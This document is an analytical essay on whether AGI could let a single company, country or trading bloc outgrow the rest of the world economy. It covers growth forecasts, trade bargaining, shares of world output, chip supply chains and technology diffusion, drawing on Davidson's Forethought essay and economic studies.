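People in the AI industry expect faster growth. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on growth of 10 to 15 percent, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner on 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s, which the article interprets as growth of 100 percent a year.

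Anthropic published three scenarios for the American economy in September 2026. In the fastest, output grows by 15 percent a year. Even at that rate, output takes nearly five years to double, which is too slow for Davidson's example. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that the company's model calculates only what the economy could supply, not whether anyone could afford to buy it.

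Nolan also reports a reply from the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, who dismiss double-digit growth within the next decade. Moll thinks it would require five things at once: automation spreading faster than it ever has, AI starting to improve itself, people continuing to buy what AI makes cheap, enough total demand to absorb the extra output, and no major cyber incident that damages trust and investment. He suspects that people in the industry are extrapolating from their own part of the economy. His objection is more about the next decade than the limits of an automated economy, so he and Binder could both be right if AGI arrived late.

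### Could one company win the race?

A single company would need the fastest growth of all, because it would start with very little physical capital. In an appendix to his Forethought essay, Davidson imagines one company automating AI research first and gaining a temporary monopoly on the best AI. The company would soon control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, but very few factories. To outgrow everyone else, it would have to own more than half of the world's physical capital before a rival caught up.

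The company could not buy that much physical capital. Spending $1 trillion a year, more than the American government spends on physical capital, would add little to a world total of about $400 trillion. The company would need machines that build more machines. Davidson generously assumes the company has $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months. If that stock doubles every month, it reaches $256 trillion after eight months and $512 trillion after nine.

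He expected yearly doubling soon after AGI. At that rate, the company's $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months, so he bet against it. A country that owned a quarter of the world's capital would start much closer to the rest of the world, with $100 trillion against $300 trillion. It would catch up in fewer than two doublings if the others didn't grow.

Davidson later added a correction to the essay. He had focused on how fast robots could multiply immediately after AGI because he assumed manufacturers learn mainly by making things. If the rest of the world got AGI while it still had more factories than the company, the rest of the world's next doubling would give it more experience than the company had ever had. It would then build better machines and pull away from the company. In the public exchange about the essay, Davidson accepted that much smarter AI might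 learn far more from each machine it built. In that case, the company could stay ahead as long as its AI was better.

Davidson now counts the time the company has from when the software-driven intelligence explosion fades. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how shortages of computing power for experiments and of training data may slow that explosion. As in Kokotajlo's Israel example, the company has to be ahead in physical capital by the time its rivals' AI catches up. The correction raises Davidson's estimate of the company's chances because its robots have to double every month only after it has had more time for experiments and far better AI to design them, rather than as soon as AGI arrives.

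In the most plausible version Davidson could construct, the company had a lead of about six months, $250 billion of physical capital, and robots that doubled in number in about a month at first and then faster. To reach $400 trillion in six months, its capital would have to double between ten and eleven times, or once every 17 days on average. If the doubling time stayed at a month, the company would have only $16 trillion by then. Davidson still bet against the company, though he thought its chances were better than he had before.

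### Growth so far

The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth in American economic data and found none. In 2021, Davidson took this as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would happen within about 20 years.

AI spread gradually in 2026, according to figures Nolan reports. An index from the payments company Ramp, based on business card and invoice spending, found that 56.1 percent of businesses paid for AI in August, up 0.4 percentage points from July. Among the 1 percent of firms that spend most on AI, monthly spending per employee fell from $7,976 to $7,205. Ramp warns that this sample is small. The price of AI output had also fallen by 41 percent since March, so firms could have used more AI while spending less. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, believes that, apart from coding agents, AI companies have not yet built anything that meaningfully raises the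 productivity of most office workers.

These figures measure spending on AI, and Kharazian's view is a judgement, so neither shows how much AI has added to output. GDP might also be slow to reflect AI's effects. In Binder's account, early in the build-out investors would bid up the price of machinery and construction labour, and robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years, while the economy as a whole would take several years to double.

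## Can a country leave behind the partners it trades with?

The growth equations in which a larger country can pull away treat each country as a closed economy. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson accepts that trade changes the result. If the United States and Britain trade extensively, factories in each country use parts and machines from the other, so each country's growth depends on what both produce. The two then grow as one economy, and the largest trading bloc has the advantage of size, rather than the largest country.

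### Why the leader needs more than half of world output

Suppose that every country gets AGI at the same time, and that the United States, with 25 percent of world output, stops trading while the others trade freely among themselves. In Davidson's equation the growth rate is proportional to output, so the other countries at first grow three times as fast, say at 3 percent a year while the United States grows at 1 percent. If initial world output is set at 100, their output rises from 75 to 750 in 30 years, while American output rises from 25 to about 36. The American share of world output falls to less than 5 percent.

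The same equation implies that a leader with more than half of world output could stop trading with the rest of the world and still outgrow it. If world output is Y and the leader's share is s, then without trade the leader grows at the rate kYs and the rest of the world at kY(1 − s). The difference is kY(2s − 1), which is positive only if s is greater than one half.

But a bare majority gives only a slight advantage. Under this equation, a leader that starts with 51 percent has to grow almost 200-fold before its share reaches 90 percent. A leader that starts with 60 percent has to grow 16-fold, and one that starts with 70 percent only sixfold.

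The threshold of one half also assumes that all the other countries form a single bloc and that both sides have the same k, the constant for how much growth an economy gets from its output. If the others split into several blocs, the leader needs only to be larger than the largest of them. If the leader has twice the others' k, it needs only a third of world output, or about 10 percent if growth rises less steeply with size (c = 1.32 instead of 2). A country that keeps a big advantage in technology therefore needs much less than half of world output, but trade tends to wear down that advantage because partners can learn from what they buy.

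Davidson doubts that a country with less than half of world output could trade its way up to half, because the outcome of a negotiation depends on what each side gets if the talks fail. A country with 25 percent would shrink towards irrelevance without trade, so it could not demand terms that raised its share. He thinks the natural bargain would split the gains from trade so that each country's share stayed constant, and he points out that the United States has not traded its way to a majority of world output in the past hundred years.

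### What cutting off trade would cost

Growth also requires particular things, such as roads, solar panels, robots and chipmaking machines, and no country produces all of them. Chips are the hardest case. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the most advanced chips, and the leading manufacturer that uses them is TSMC, in Taiwan. Taiwan makes 90 percent of the world's high-end chips, according to the New York Times reporter Tripp Mickle in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. Davidson writes that if the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover all of ASML's progress before it could produce more chips.

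A confidential 2022 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, predicted that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American output by 11 percent, in the country's largest economic crisis since the Great Depression, according to Taiwan News. The financial site Finviz, relaying the New York Times, gives a fall of 16 percent for China. These second-hand figures cover only the loss of Taiwan's chips, so an end to all trade would reduce output more. They also describe an economy in which people do most of the work, whereas chips would do much of it after AGI. A country cut off from trade could keep running the chips it already had, but it could not add to its digital workforce until it had built its own supply chain.

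The United States has made limited progress in reducing its dependence on chips made in Taiwan. TSMC plans six factories in Arizona, and the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* reports that one is operating, with high yields. President Biden offered chip makers billions of dollars to build in the United States, and President Trump threatened tariffs, yet Taiwan News found that American technology companies had largely resisted moving their orders away from Taiwan. Buying there saves each company money but exposes the whole country to the risk of a cut-off.

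Davidson compares three ways a leader with more than half of world output might handle trade. If trade stays open, everyone grows quickly and the leader does not outgrow the others. If the leader stops trading suddenly, output drops on both sides and then recovers, and the leader outgrows the others. If it withdraws gradually while building the industries it lacks, its output never falls but grows more slowly than it would have with trade. Davidson finds the gradual withdrawal especially plausible.

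For the sudden break, he imagines, as an illustration and not an estimate, that output everywhere falls to a third of its previous level. If the leader starts with 60 units of output and the others with 40, the leader drops to 20 and the others to about 13. The leader still has 60 percent of the total, so it still grows faster.

The example assumes that both sides lose the same proportion of their output. If the leader's output fell to a third while the others' fell only to a half, each side would have 20 units, and the leader would have lost its advantage. Either side could lose more. A small bloc usually relies more on trade than a large one, and the chip industry estimates that China would lose more than the United States. But if ASML, TSMC and most of their suppliers were in the countries left behind, the leader might have more to rebuild.

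How long the loss would last depends on how fast economies are growing when the country leaves. If output doubled every 30 years, the country would need about 48 years to grow back from a threefold loss. If output doubled every year, it would need 19 months, and if it doubled every week, 11 days. Davidson concludes that a few weeks of slower growth might seem a small sacrifice for dominance. But under his own equation, an economy that shrinks to a third of its size also grows at a third of its former rate, so recovery would take nearly twice as long unless the country could restore the missing industries faster than its whole economy grew. Still, a country would recover sooner if growth were faster, which gives a leader reason to keep trading at first and to separate late.

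Governments already accept some cost to separate their chip industries. *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026), from ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, describes a 25 percent tariff that the Trump administration imposed on a narrow category of chips in January 2026, citing national security. Such a tariff makes imports more expensive but does not end them. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models the United States restricting chip exports to China step by step until American firms have lost all their Chinese revenue. Firms in China, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea could pick up those sales, unless Washington also restricted foreign products made with American technology. A gradual break costs the leading country less at any one time, but it gives other countries time to replace it as a supplier.

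### The threat to leave

A leader with more than half of world output might never have to stop trading with its partners to outgrow them. In the example with 60 and 40 units, both sides would lose two thirds of their output if talks failed, and the smaller side would then fall further and further behind. The leader could offer to keep trading on terms that let its share go on rising. Its partners would do better to accept, since their share would fall either way and accepting would avoid the loss of output.

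The partners have to believe the threat, though. A government that cared mainly about its citizens' income would be reluctant to give up two thirds of it, even briefly, and its partners would know this. The threat is more believable if the government cares most about its share of world output, or if growth is so fast that the loss would last only weeks. The government must also be able to control its own companies. Davidson's bargain is between two unified sides, but most trade takes place between firms, and an American firm has little reason to refuse a profitable sale to protect America's share of world output.

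### Who would profit from better chip machines?

The bargaining also takes place within each industry. In Davidson's example, American AI systems show German workers how to build robots with existing German machines. If one American company controlled the best AI, it could charge monopoly prices and take most of the gains. If several companies competed, the German factory owners might keep most of the gains. One reader replied that superintelligent systems would be clever enough to coordinate instead of undercutting one another, unless regulation stopped them.

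Even if American companies took the profits, output produced in Germany would count as German GDP, and the German government could tax it. A country's companies could therefore own much of the world economy while the country's own share of output stayed well below half. Kokotajlo agreed that foreign governments would collect a substantial part of the profits if the leader let them. But he compared the situation to European colonisation in Africa, America and India. Colonisers built factories, mines and railways there, often through peaceful trade, and having these on their own soil did not keep those places from falling under European control.

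In the public exchange after the essay, the two men discussed their disagreement using ASML as an example. Davidson imagined that a company called OpenBrain reaches AGI first, and that its AI combines with ASML's knowledge to produce a much better EUV machine. He was unsure which company would get the profits. ASML has a near-monopoly, and if OpenBrain is only six months ahead, ASML can refuse a bad offer and wait to deal with the next company that develops comparable AI. If OpenBrain tried to do without ASML, its rival could work with ASML and narrow OpenBrain's lead.

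Kokotajlo thought OpenBrain would find a way around ASML. It could buy the company, hack it and steal its data, or pay its employees to leave. It could also offer ASML's suppliers enormous sums to work for OpenBrain, and then build its own machines in less than six months. He added that ASML was probably the best example Davidson could have found, because robots, raw materials and ordinary manufacturing come from many competing firms, which would struggle to hold out together.

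Davidson agreed that ASML was one of the hardest cases for OpenBrain, but he thought many other chip suppliers had monopolies about as strong as TSMC's. He doubted that hacking would work, because these companies already expect it and keep their secrets in employees' heads and on machines with no internet connection. Going to ASML's suppliers instead would take many months, since ASML built its factories from many years of those suppliers' output. He worried more that OpenBrain could use sabotage to stop anyone else from developing superintelligence for years, which would leave ASML with no other buyer to wait for. He said this was probably Kokotajlo's strongest argument.

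How much ASML can demand depends heavily on the length of OpenBrain's lead. If the lead is six months, ASML gives up six months of extra profit by waiting, while OpenBrain could lose its entire lead, so ASML can ask for a lot. If the lead is ten years, ASML cannot wait that long, and OpenBrain has time to build a replacement. Davidson's objection is therefore most serious for scenarios in which a small country or a single company wins with a lead of a few months, and less serious for a large country that is many years ahead.

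They also disagreed about what ASML could do with the money. Davidson thought suppliers and foreign governments could keep growing by spending their earnings on AI and new machines. Kokotajlo expected OpenBrain to keep its best technology for itself, sell only the second best, and refuse even that to anyone who might become a competitor. In that case, a partner could become rich and still be unable to buy the machines that produce growth.

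### When a fast-growing country's exports become cheaper

Trade can also pass income to a leader's partners through prices, without any hard bargaining. *The World Income Distribution* (Acemoglu and Ventura, 2002) models a world in which each country makes different goods and sells them to the others. A country that builds up machinery faster than its partners produces more of its own goods and has to lower their price to sell them all. This worsens its terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports. Investing at home becomes less profitable, while the country's growing demand for imports makes investing abroad more profitable. In the model, even a small amount of trade brings every country to the same long-run growth rate.

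The size of the effect follows from one equation:

p = (μ / y)^(1/(ε − 1))

Here p is the country's terms of trade, y is its income relative to the world's, μ is the number of different goods it makes, and ε measures how readily buyers switch to other countries' goods when the country's prices rise. Acemoglu and Ventura estimate ε at 2.6. If a country doubles its income relative to a partner without making any new kinds of goods, the price of its exports relative to the partner's falls by about 35 percent. The return on its investment falls by about 12 percent if traded goods make up 30 percent of spending.

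Acemoglu and Ventura's evidence comes from changes in countries' terms of trade between 1965 and 1985. A simple comparison shows no relationship between growth and export prices, perhaps because better technology can raise both. They therefore tried to isolate the growth that came from building up capital, which tends to be faster in countries far below their long-run income. They found that one percentage point of faster growth went with a fall of 0.6 points in the terms of trade (0.7 in an earlier working paper). They describe the test as preliminary, and it covers ordinary growth in a period when no country had anything like AGI.

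The models behind the case for a runaway lead omit this effect. Davidson's equation has only one kind of output, and Sytsma's two-bloc model for RAND has only one good, so neither side's exports can become cheaper than the other's.

It is doubtful that the effect would restrain an AI leader, because such a leader might create the conditions in which it disappears. If the leader can make everything its partners make, buyers can easily substitute one country's goods for another's, so ε is very high and expansion hardly lowers the leader's prices. If the leader also needs few imports, export prices matter little to it. If traded goods made up 5 percent of spending instead of 30, the same 35 percent fall in export prices would lower the return on investment by only about 2 percent. Acemoglu and Ventura note that the effect vanishes in a fully closed economy, and that very small differences between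 countries can then produce arbitrarily large differences in income.

The leader could also keep inventing new goods. If μ in the equation rises as fast as relative income, export prices do not fall. Acemoglu and Ventura found that their result still holds when countries choose which goods to make and how many, but an economy in which AI does the inventing might add new goods much faster than the economies they had in mind.

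Some income would still reach the partners. A leader that could make every manufactured good would still need ores, land and perhaps human services from abroad. As its own products became cheaper, it would have to trade more of them for each tonne of copper. Its partners would get richer, and those with scarce minerals might get very rich.

Equal growth rates would not guarantee similar incomes either. In the model, countries with cheaper investment end up permanently richer. With Acemoglu and Ventura's numbers, a country that could build machines at half its partner's cost would end up with about 40 times the income of an otherwise identical partner, or 98 percent of their combined output. They acknowledge that the model predicts larger income differences than the data show, so the figure is probably too high. But even if trade eventually stopped the gap from growing, the leader could already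 be far ahead.

### Could the winning bloc split again?

If a bloc with just over half of world output can leave everyone else behind, the same reasoning applies inside the bloc. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output. Fifty-one of them form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer that nobody form the first bloc.

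But foresight does not necessarily prevent the first split. Two people with equal shares are safe from each other because neither has more than half. In a group of three, two can drop the third. A group of four is safe if everyone thinks ahead, because it would take three of them to drop the fourth, and one of those three would be dropped next. Groups of five, six or seven are unsafe because four members can form a safe group and drop the rest. Groups of eight are safe again, as are groups of 16, 32 and 64. So 64 of the original 100 could leave the other 36 behind without fearing a second split. Real countries are unequal and make mistakes, so the exact number means little, but the example shows that a cautious group might simply choose a larger bloc.

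Davidson gives four reasons why the precedent might not stop a bloc. The first is that people take such risks anyway, as when groups stage coups even though a successful coup makes the next one more likely. This explains why some blocs would try, but a cautious ally could still refuse to join.

Ideology is one of the two replies he finds especially compelling. A bloc of democracies might exclude authoritarian states and trust that no smaller group within it would ever have as strong a reason to exclude the rest. But governments change, and national interest has often divided countries with the same form of government. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and its main allies together produce about another quarter. Once this bloc had outgrown everyone else, the United States would need only a slightly larger share of the bloc's output to be able to outgrow its allies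 too. The allies would have to rely on American goodwill or find some way to constrain the United States.

His third reply is that the bloc's members might use AI to make a binding promise never to split. Nobody has built such a technology. If it existed, the leader could also use it to promise countries outside the bloc that it would not outgrow them, which would remove one reason for those countries to resist.

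The other reply Davidson finds compelling is that the winner might be a single country, whose government could stop 51 percent of its economy from breaking away. This works better than the other replies because a country already has courts, taxes and police, while an alliance has no government above its members. One reader of the essay asked where the government's power would come from once a few people owned most of the machines. If that power rests on the population, and the population has become relatively poor, the owners might be able to break away without the government being able to stop them.

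## Could one country or bloc reach half of world output?

A leader needs more than half of world output before it can stop trading with everyone else and still outgrow them. The United States and its allies may already produce that much, or they may be more than ten percentage points short, depending on how one compares prices between countries.

### Two measures of a country's share

When output is converted to dollars at market exchange rates, the United States produces about a quarter of the world's total and China about a sixth. Statistics Times' *Projected World GDP Ranking* (2026), which uses figures from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), puts the American lead at $11.2 trillion in 2026. That is about 9 percent of the $126 trillion in world output that the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects for the year.

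The other way to compare countries' output is purchasing power parity (PPP), which values the same goods at the same prices everywhere. A haircut or a bus ride costs much less in China than in the United States, so market exchange rates make Chinese output look smaller than it is. At PPP, the IMF gives China 19.6 percent of world output in 2025 and the United States 14.6 percent. In *ICP 2021*, the World Bank found that high prices add nearly ten percentage points to North America's share at market rates, and nearly 16 to the share of high-income countries as a group.

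Purchasing power parity (PPP) suits this question better than market exchange rates. A leader that has stopped trading grows by building things at home, and a power station supplies the same electricity whatever its cost in dollars. Market rates better reflect what a country can buy abroad, such as a Dutch chipmaking machine, so they matter more while the leader still trades. Neither measure is precise, because both include haircuts and restaurant meals, which don't help build more robots.

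In his Forethought essay, Davidson puts the United States' share of world output at 25 percent, measured at market exchange rates, and China's at about 20 percent, measured at purchasing power parity (PPP). He therefore uses the measure that makes each country look larger. The table applies both measures to both countries. Its last column shows the share each country would have if its output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, as Davidson assumes.

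| Country and measure | Share now | Growth needed to reach half, relative to everyone else | Share after eightfold relative growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, market rates | 25% | 3-fold | 73% |
| United States, PPP | 14.6% | 5.8-fold | 58% |
| China, market rates | about 16.5% | 5-fold | 61% |
| China, PPP | 19.6% | 4.1-fold | 66% |

If the United States grew a constant ten percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world, with growth compounded continuously, it would reach half of world output in 11 years from a starting share of 25 percent, and in almost 18 years from 14.6 percent.

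An alliance would start much closer to half of world output than a single country. Davidson counts the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia as a possible bloc, and his rounded figures for them add up to 50.5 percent. That slim majority depends on the EU, without which the bloc would have only 35.5 percent. The bloc has no majority at PPP, where even the 43 economies that the IMF classes as advanced, including South Korea and Taiwan, together produce only 39.4 percent of world output. A rival bloc would be further from half. China and Russia together produce 23 percent at PPP, and adding India, which has its own disputes with China, would bring them to about 31 percent.

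At ordinary growth rates, the United States is not moving towards half of world output. In October the IMF forecast 2026 growth of 2.3 percent for the United States and 3.1 percent for the world, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026), so the American share at PPP is shrinking slightly. The IMF forecasts that China will grow by 4.5 percent this year and 4 percent next year, as SteelOrbis reports in *IMF forecasts global economic growth to slow to 3.1 percent in 2026* (2026). China would take more than 80 years to reach half of world output at PPP at this year's rates, and nearly 200 at next year's.

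### Where the figure of 70 percent comes from

Davidson thinks it quite plausible that the United States could pass half of world output because of its lead in AI. He points out that Britain's share rose eightfold "during the industrial revolution" and writes that a similar rise would put the United States at about 70 percent.

His footnotes show that the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, not to America's 25 percent share of world output. That ratio is now 1 to 3, so an eightfold rise would make it 8 to 3, giving America about 73 percent of the total. Britain's exact factor of 8.6 would give 74 percent, so his arithmetic is sound and slightly cautious.

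A bigger problem is that Britain's eightfold rise took place between 1500 and 1900, but the industrial revolution began only around 1760, when British productivity had already been growing for a century. If Britain had gained on the rest of the world at an even pace throughout, the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's would have only about doubled between 1760 and 1900. The same gain would lift the United States from 25 percent of world output to about 41 percent at market exchange rates, and from 14.6 percent to about 27 percent at PPP. These figures are rough because Britain's actual gains were less even, but they suggest that the industrial revolution alone is not a precedent for a country with a quarter of world output reaching half.

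Davidson's figure of 8 percent for Britain's share of world output in 1900 excludes India and the rest of the empire. Including them would make the share much larger, but Britain acquired that output by conquest, so the larger figure would be little evidence of how fast one country can outgrow others.

Britain also did not industrialise alone. The economist Robin Hanson's blog post *Britain Was Too Small* quotes an *American Economic Review* study that modelled Britain's trade during the industrial revolution. Income per person in Britain rose by 45 percent between the 1760s and the 1850s. In the model, it would have risen by only 5 percent if a victorious France had cut Britain off from the markets and raw materials of Europe, Africa and Asia. Losing trade with the Americas would have mattered much less, because Britain could have bought cotton, sugar and timber elsewhere. Hanson concludes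 that Western Europe, rather than Britain, was the unit that industrialised. Britain gained only a little on its neighbours, much less than Western Europe gained on the rest of the world.

If AI follows this pattern, the country that starts the boom will share much of it with its trading partners, and a bloc is more likely than a single country to reach half of world output. A leader that withdrew from trade early to keep the gains might lose most of them.

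None of this limits what AI could do. Britain's workforce could grow only as fast as its population, whereas an economy with AGI could build workers. So the British figure can't support the case for the United States reaching 70 percent. That case has to rest on how fast machines can multiply and who has them first.

### Who has what a rapid rise would require

The United States has a large lead in AI. In May 2025 it had about 74 percent of the world's computing capacity for AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a report by the White House Council of Economic Advisers. The estimate comes from an Epoch AI dataset that covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, so the true share could be quite different, especially if Chinese owners disclose less than American ones. China also depends on American hardware to train almost all of its AI models.

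Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the Chinese state also spends heavily. The Council cites an estimate of $56 billion in Chinese public spending on AI in 2025. Adding that to China's private investment reduces the American lead from about 12 to 1 to less than 2 to 1, although the years differ and the American figure leaves out public money.

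China's advantage is in physical production. It accounts for almost 30 percent of world investment at PPP, up from 6.4 percent in 1992, according to *The World in PPP* (2026), by EAC-PM, the council that advises India's prime minister on the economy. Since China produces just under 20 percent of world output, the share of output it invests is about one and a half times the world average. A country that reinvests more of its output can grow faster than a rival of the same size. Some of this investment goes into housing, which doesn't produce other goods. But China also has the world's largest manufacturing sector, generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and installs more industrial robots than any other country.

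Davidson accepts that China could pass half of world output if it led in AI, and thinks this is more likely if developing superintelligence takes a massive industrial build-out. China's advantages would matter most once growth depended on making robots, power stations and more chips, while the American advantages would matter most in an intelligence explosion that ran mainly on existing chips.

Whether a lead in AI can make up for a smaller industrial base depends on how quickly industry doubles. Suppose China has twice as much of the relevant industry as the United States, and that industry doubles every year once a country has AGI, roughly the pace Binder calculated. The United States would draw level by getting AGI one year earlier. If industry doubled only every three years, the United States would need a three-year lead. So slow physical growth favours the country with more factories,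 and a lead of a few months in AI would help the United States little unless its industry could double very quickly.

### The White House's "second Great Divergence"

Historians use the term "Great Divergence" for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. In a recent report, the Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI will bring a second one. The Council is not neutral, because it works for a president who has declared that America will win the AI race, and the report ends with a chapter on his policies.

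Even so, the Council claims less than the title of its paper suggests. It ranks the United States first on most measures of AI investment, performance and adoption, with China second and the EU third. But it does not forecast any country's share of world output, and it notes that the past 25 years were a period of convergence, in which many developing countries grew faster than the richest ones. It also excludes AGI from its analysis, and Davidson's argument applies only in the case of AGI.

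The Council's table of outside estimates is more useful for this question. The calculations here assume that AI raises American output and has no effect on output elsewhere. The Penn Wharton Budget Model estimates a gain of 1.5 percent over ten years, which would raise a 25 percent share of world output to 25.3 percent. Alonso and colleagues estimate a long-run gain of between 4.7 and 19.5 percent, and the top figure would bring the American share to about 28 percent. That figure applies if AI mostly replaces unskilled labour, which would remove one of the main advantages of poorer countries. Aldasoro and colleagues, in a working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, estimate a gain as high as 45 percent over ten years, which would still leave the United States with only a third of world output.

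All but one of the estimates in the table assume that AI replaces human labour only in part. The exception is a 2001 model by Hanson, in which machines can do every human task and the economy grows by 45 percent a year. If the United States grew at that rate and the rest of the world at 3 percent, the US share of world output would rise from a quarter to half in a little over three years. Whether a country can reach half therefore depends almost entirely on whether AI can do nearly all work, and on how long the leader has such AI to itself.

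The Council argues that the lowest estimates already look too low, because AI-related investment added 1.3 percent to American GDP at an annual rate in the first half of 2025. But that gain came from building data centres and buying equipment. It doesn't show that the estimates are too low, because they concern what AI will add to output over ten years. Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026) quotes the IMF's more cautious view that it "remains to be seen" whether the surge in demand will lead to faster productivity growth.

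The IMF sees growth becoming more uneven across countries. 32 economies now account for 95 percent of world growth, down from 54 in April. AI is part of the reason, but so is the war in the Middle East, which has pushed several Gulf economies into deep recessions.

The gains from AI investment also spread beyond the country that spends the money. Taiwan and South Korea supply almost two thirds of the additional trade in computing hardware, while the United States and China accounted for more than 75 percent of net AI-related imports last year. The Straits Times reports that the imports needed for American AI investment will offset its boost to American growth, and that the IMF raised its forecasts especially for hardware suppliers such as South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. An American company that buys a Taiwanese chip may strengthen America's position in AI, but making the chip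 adds to Taiwan's output.

### Where goods are made and who owns the producers

A factory in Germany adds to German GDP even if an American company owns it. The profits that go to the owner add to American national income, which measures what a country's residents earn, wherever the production takes place.

A country's GDP and national income could differ greatly after AGI. If the United States produced 30 percent of world output, and American companies received 40 percent of the value of everything produced elsewhere, after paying local taxes, Americans would receive 58 percent of the world's income.

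Davidson expects something like this split. American AI would do the cognitive work, but most of the workers, factories and raw materials it needs are in other countries, so he thinks most manufacturing after AGI would take place outside the United States, even if the American lead in AI were large. The pattern would then persist, because the first self-replicating robots would be spread across the world and each generation would build the next in the same place. This argument is hard to reconcile with the 70 percent projection, which Forethought published in the same essay.

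Both could be true in two ways. The first is for the United States to sell AI services abroad. When a data centre in Virginia runs an AI system for a German factory, the fee counts as American output, so the United States could reach a very large share of world output if competition did not drive down the price of these services. The data centres would also have to be in the United States, and some new ones will not be, since OpenAI and Nvidia are helping to build several in the United Arab Emirates. The second way is for the United States to build enough factories of its own, which takes time and means turning down profitable business abroad. Davidson notes that a ban on selling AI services to foreigners would massively reduce American companies' revenue and might hand their customers to Chinese competitors.

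Davidson leaves open whether American companies could use their profits to buy up most of the world's physical capital over time. If they did, they could decide where to reinvest and gradually move production home. But a factory's foreign owner depends on the host government, which can tax the factory, block the export of its machines or seize it. In a war or a complete break in trade, the host keeps the factory. Location therefore matters more than ownership for a leader that wants to do without the rest of the world.

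AI might weaken that rule. Suppose a German factory ran on AI systems in American data centres. If the government seized the factory, the owner could switch off the AI, leaving the government with machines it could not operate well. Davidson also asks whether American companies could instruct their AI not to help anyone copy the technology. Either form of control would work only until the host country had its own AI that could run the factory.

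China would face less of this problem if it led in AI, because it already has many of the factories and workers at home. A Chinese lead might therefore raise China's share of world output more than an equal American lead would raise America's.

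## Would rivals catch up by copying?

A leader that keeps its factories at home can still lose its lead if other countries learn to build the same things. Technology can spread to them through sale, imitation, migration or theft, a process called technological diffusion. In his Forethought essay, Davidson treats diffusion as the most convincing objection to his argument and the part he is least sure about.

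### Why copying is cheaper than inventing

A rival who knows which of an inventor's experiments worked can skip many of those that failed. AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments rather than for training the models they release, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Even knowing that something is possible helps, because a rival can then be confident that the effort is worth making.

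Published results help rivals copy an advance. When OpenAI announced o1, the first of the "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering, it included a chart showing that o1 did better when it used more computing power to answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such models much easier to reproduce. Several other labs released reasoning models within months, and some trained them with several times less computing power. A small academic team also came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

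A company can also train its model on a better model's answers, which is often called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Epoch AI says that distilling DeepSeek's R1 model took only about 4 billion tokens (pieces of words), while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. It estimates from patchy evidence that distillation lets a company match a leading model with several times less computing power. But much smaller models lose some of the original's abilities, and a company that wants strong reasoning probably still has to do its own large-scale training by trial and error.

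Employees who change jobs take knowledge with them, but they often move to the leading country. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Rivals can also buy a product and take it apart. Davidson thinks it unrealistic to stop another country from getting hold of a single chip, phone or robot. Rivals can spy, too. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but Kokotajlo pointed out in 2019 that the Soviets still needed four more years to build their own.

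### Which countries have caught up

Japan and South Korea show how far copying can take a country. According to a chart in Davidson's essay, inflation-adjusted output per person in 2022 was about $47,000 in both countries, compared with about $52,000 in the United States. It was about $19,000 in China and about $7,000 in India.

The existence of a technology elsewhere is not enough for a country to catch up, and some countries have fallen further behind. Income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, even though Mali could in principle have copied two centuries of British inventions.

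*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, and adopted newer ones faster. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) separated when a technology arrives in a country from how much the country then uses it. For example, it plotted the number of telephone lines relative to output over time and found that the curve had much the same shape in every country. A curve lay further to the right if telephones had arrived later, and lower if the country used them less.

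Comin and Mestieri applied this method to 25 technologies in 139 countries. Technologies took an average of 42 years to reach a country, and over two centuries this delay shrank most in the countries that had been slowest. But non-Western countries used a technology about half as intensively as Western ones, and this gap was wider for recent technologies than for those invented 200 years ago. The average income of Western countries rose from 1.9 times that of the others in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000, and Comin and Mestieri attribute about three quarters of the increase to differences in how technologies spread.

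Followers seem to do somewhat better with more recent technologies. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the data to newer digital and renewable energy technologies and found that the average delay fell from 50 years for technologies that appeared before 1950 to 15 years for those that appeared after 2000. Developing economies still use technologies only 53 percent as intensively as advanced economies do, but the gap shows signs of closing for the post-2000 technologies. An older study, *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito), found that countries converged by about 4 percent a year within a typical technology, which would halve a gap in about 17 years.

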